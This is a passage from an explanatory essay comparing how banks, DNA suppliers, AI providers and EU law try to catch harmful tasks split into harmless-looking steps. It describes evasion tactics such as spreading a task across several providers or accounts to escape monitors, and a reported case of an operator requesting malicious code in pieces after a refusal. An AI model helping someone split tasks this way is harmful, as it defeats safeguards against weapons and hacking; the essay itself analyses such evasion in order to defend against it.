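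Biotechnology companies would have reason to object, because their orders can reveal what products they are developing. Coding the records would only partly help, because a rival with access to the service could submit a guess and see whether it matched. Hopkins recommends expanding the industry of independent screening companies. If a few of them handled most suppliers' orders, they could compare orders without a national register, but they would also become attractive targets for spies.

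### What AI providers require

AI providers also write rules about results. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid customers to use its services for weapons development or malicious hacking, however many requests the work takes. Anthropic's usage policy from September 2025 goes further and bans malicious activity coordinated across several accounts to avoid detection or get around safeguards. That ban is close to the structuring offence, except that a company enforces it by closing accounts.

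A policy written for the sum of the steps formally covers every route to the prohibited result, and it doesn't burden honest users until the provider tries to enforce it. Enforcement requires the monitors described earlier, which make errors. Someone who splits a task among three companies violates all three policies, but each company has only a third of the evidence.

*Vetted access* relaxes the safeguards for people who have shown who they are and why they need the help. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can apply for whole teams, and security researchers can apply for more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibits verified users from stealing data or testing systems without permission. In biology, OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a programme that gives vetted institutions fuller answers on topics with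 both peaceful and dangerous uses.

Vetting can also reduce the number of honest people who must be refused to stop a split task. In the treasure hunt with 100 honest players, 40 of them ask for the column, and the organisers would have to refuse all 40 to stop the cheat for certain. If 30 of the 40 get verified first, the organisers can serve them and refuse only the other ten. In the formula for the attacker's lowest success rate, *D* falls from 40 to 10, so the same number of refusals stops four times as many attacks, up to the point where it stops them all. This works only if the cheat can neither get verified nor borrow a verified player's account.

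This is unfair to the ten who remain. They might include a student without a university address or a security researcher with no employer to vouch for them. A provider could reduce the unfairness by accepting several kinds of evidence, such as published work or a reference from an existing member, though each additional kind gives an impostor another chance to get in.

European Union law on the most capable general-purpose models also includes monitoring. The AI Act requires providers of these models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms, and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

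The code calls for signatories to keep monitoring a model after release. Its examples of suitable monitoring methods include privacy-preserving logs and information about users who break the rules. Its examples of safeguards include limiting access to vetted users. Providers must submit an initial report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

These duties concern the risk from the model as a whole. The code sets no equivalent of the $10,000 total, and it doesn't require a provider to link a user's sessions or compare records with competitors. A provider could therefore miss a split task and still comply, as long as its overall risk assessment was sound. This flexibility is sensible while monitors are improving quickly, but it makes failures hard to identify from outside. A bank examiner can check whether three deposits on one day led to a report, whereas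 a regulator has to judge three conversations together to decide whether a provider should have connected them.

### Comparing the designs

| | Adding up a day's cash | Structuring offence | DNA screening | AI usage policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must see all the steps? | Each bank, for its own branches | Investigators, after the event | Each supplier, for its own orders | Each provider, for its own service |
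| What counts as one actor? | Anyone the bank knows made the deposits or had them made | One person, or several acting together | A verified customer | Usually an account |
| Must someone prove intent? | No | Yes | No | No, the provider can act on suspicion |
| What do honest users pay? | Personal details in a government database | A risk of investigation over an innocent pattern | Identity checks and delays | Stored conversations, wrong refusals and bans |

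None of these designs lets one company see what a customer does at another. The cash-reporting rules come closest, because every report goes to FinCEN and investigators can search them together. But the café owner's $4,000 deposits at each of three banks produce no reports unless one of the banks becomes suspicious. A central database contains only what each contributor recognises as reportable, and any scheme in which AI companies shared only their most suspicious requests would have the same limit.

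Deciding what counts as one actor is difficult even when everyone has shown identification. FinCEN issued guidance on businesses with a common owner after a ruling about a man with three companies who regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses. Separate companies normally count separately unless the owner runs them as one, which depends on how the money moves rather than whose name is on the account. When accounts share a payment card, AI providers could similarly check whether answers from one account turn up in another's requests.

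Rules about totals also lead companies to keep records on people who never come near the threshold. A bank can't add up a stranger's small deposits unless it records who made each one. GAO found that some banks record depositors' details for every transaction, one large bank records them from $500, and three large banks don't record them below $10,000. The stricter banks catch more split deposits, but they also hold information about many customers who only wanted to deposit $600. An AI provider faces the same choice when it decides how long to store ordinary conversations.

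Requiring proof of intent separates the café owner with daily takings from the one who is hiding something, but the IRS seizures show that it protects honest users only if the proof has to come before the penalty. In 1994 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government had to show that a person knew structuring was illegal, and Congress responded by lowering that requirement, removing the word "willfully" from the statute. Providers rarely have direct evidence of intent. An innocent user loses some time if a provider responds to a suspicious pattern by asking the user a question or consulting a reviewer, but may lose months of work if the provider bans them immediately.

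### Why keep rules about timing and form

Timing and modality rules can be enforced without seeing all the steps. A police officer can see a phone in a driver's hand without knowing where the driver was yesterday. A court can tell that officers scanned a crowd live on Monday without a record of everyone who crossed the square that month. An outcome rule that covered every route to identifying a stranger would need much more surveillance, because someone would have to track how people used each photograph, search and conversation. That is a serious drawback for a rule meant to protect privacy.

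Rules about timing and form also apply before the harm occurs. While the daylight limit held, the Baltimore planes could not photograph anyone at night, whatever questions analysts thought of later. Retention limits and checks on each query work similarly at later points. An outcome rule often applies only once the result is visible, which may be too late for the person identified or the network broken into.

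Such rules are easy to get around, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone, especially against organised groups, but a weaker reason to abolish them. A model that declines to name strangers from photographs can still deter people who are merely curious, and it doesn't need to store anyone's picture to do so.

A clear rule also makes evasion easier to recognise. Three deposits of $9,900 would not stand out without the $10,000 threshold. Recital 17 of the AI Act similarly rules out minor delays meant to get around the ban on live face recognition. A system with a built-in lag looks suspicious because the Act treats live and later use differently.

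An AI model's refusal can serve the same purpose. The Russian-speaking operator in OpenAI's report first asked for malicious code, then asked for its components after the model refused. The first request made the later ones easier to interpret. A provider that keeps a brief record of refusals could look more closely at what the same user asks next, without storing everyone else's conversations. The provider would still need to be careful, because people also rephrase questions that a model refused by mistake.
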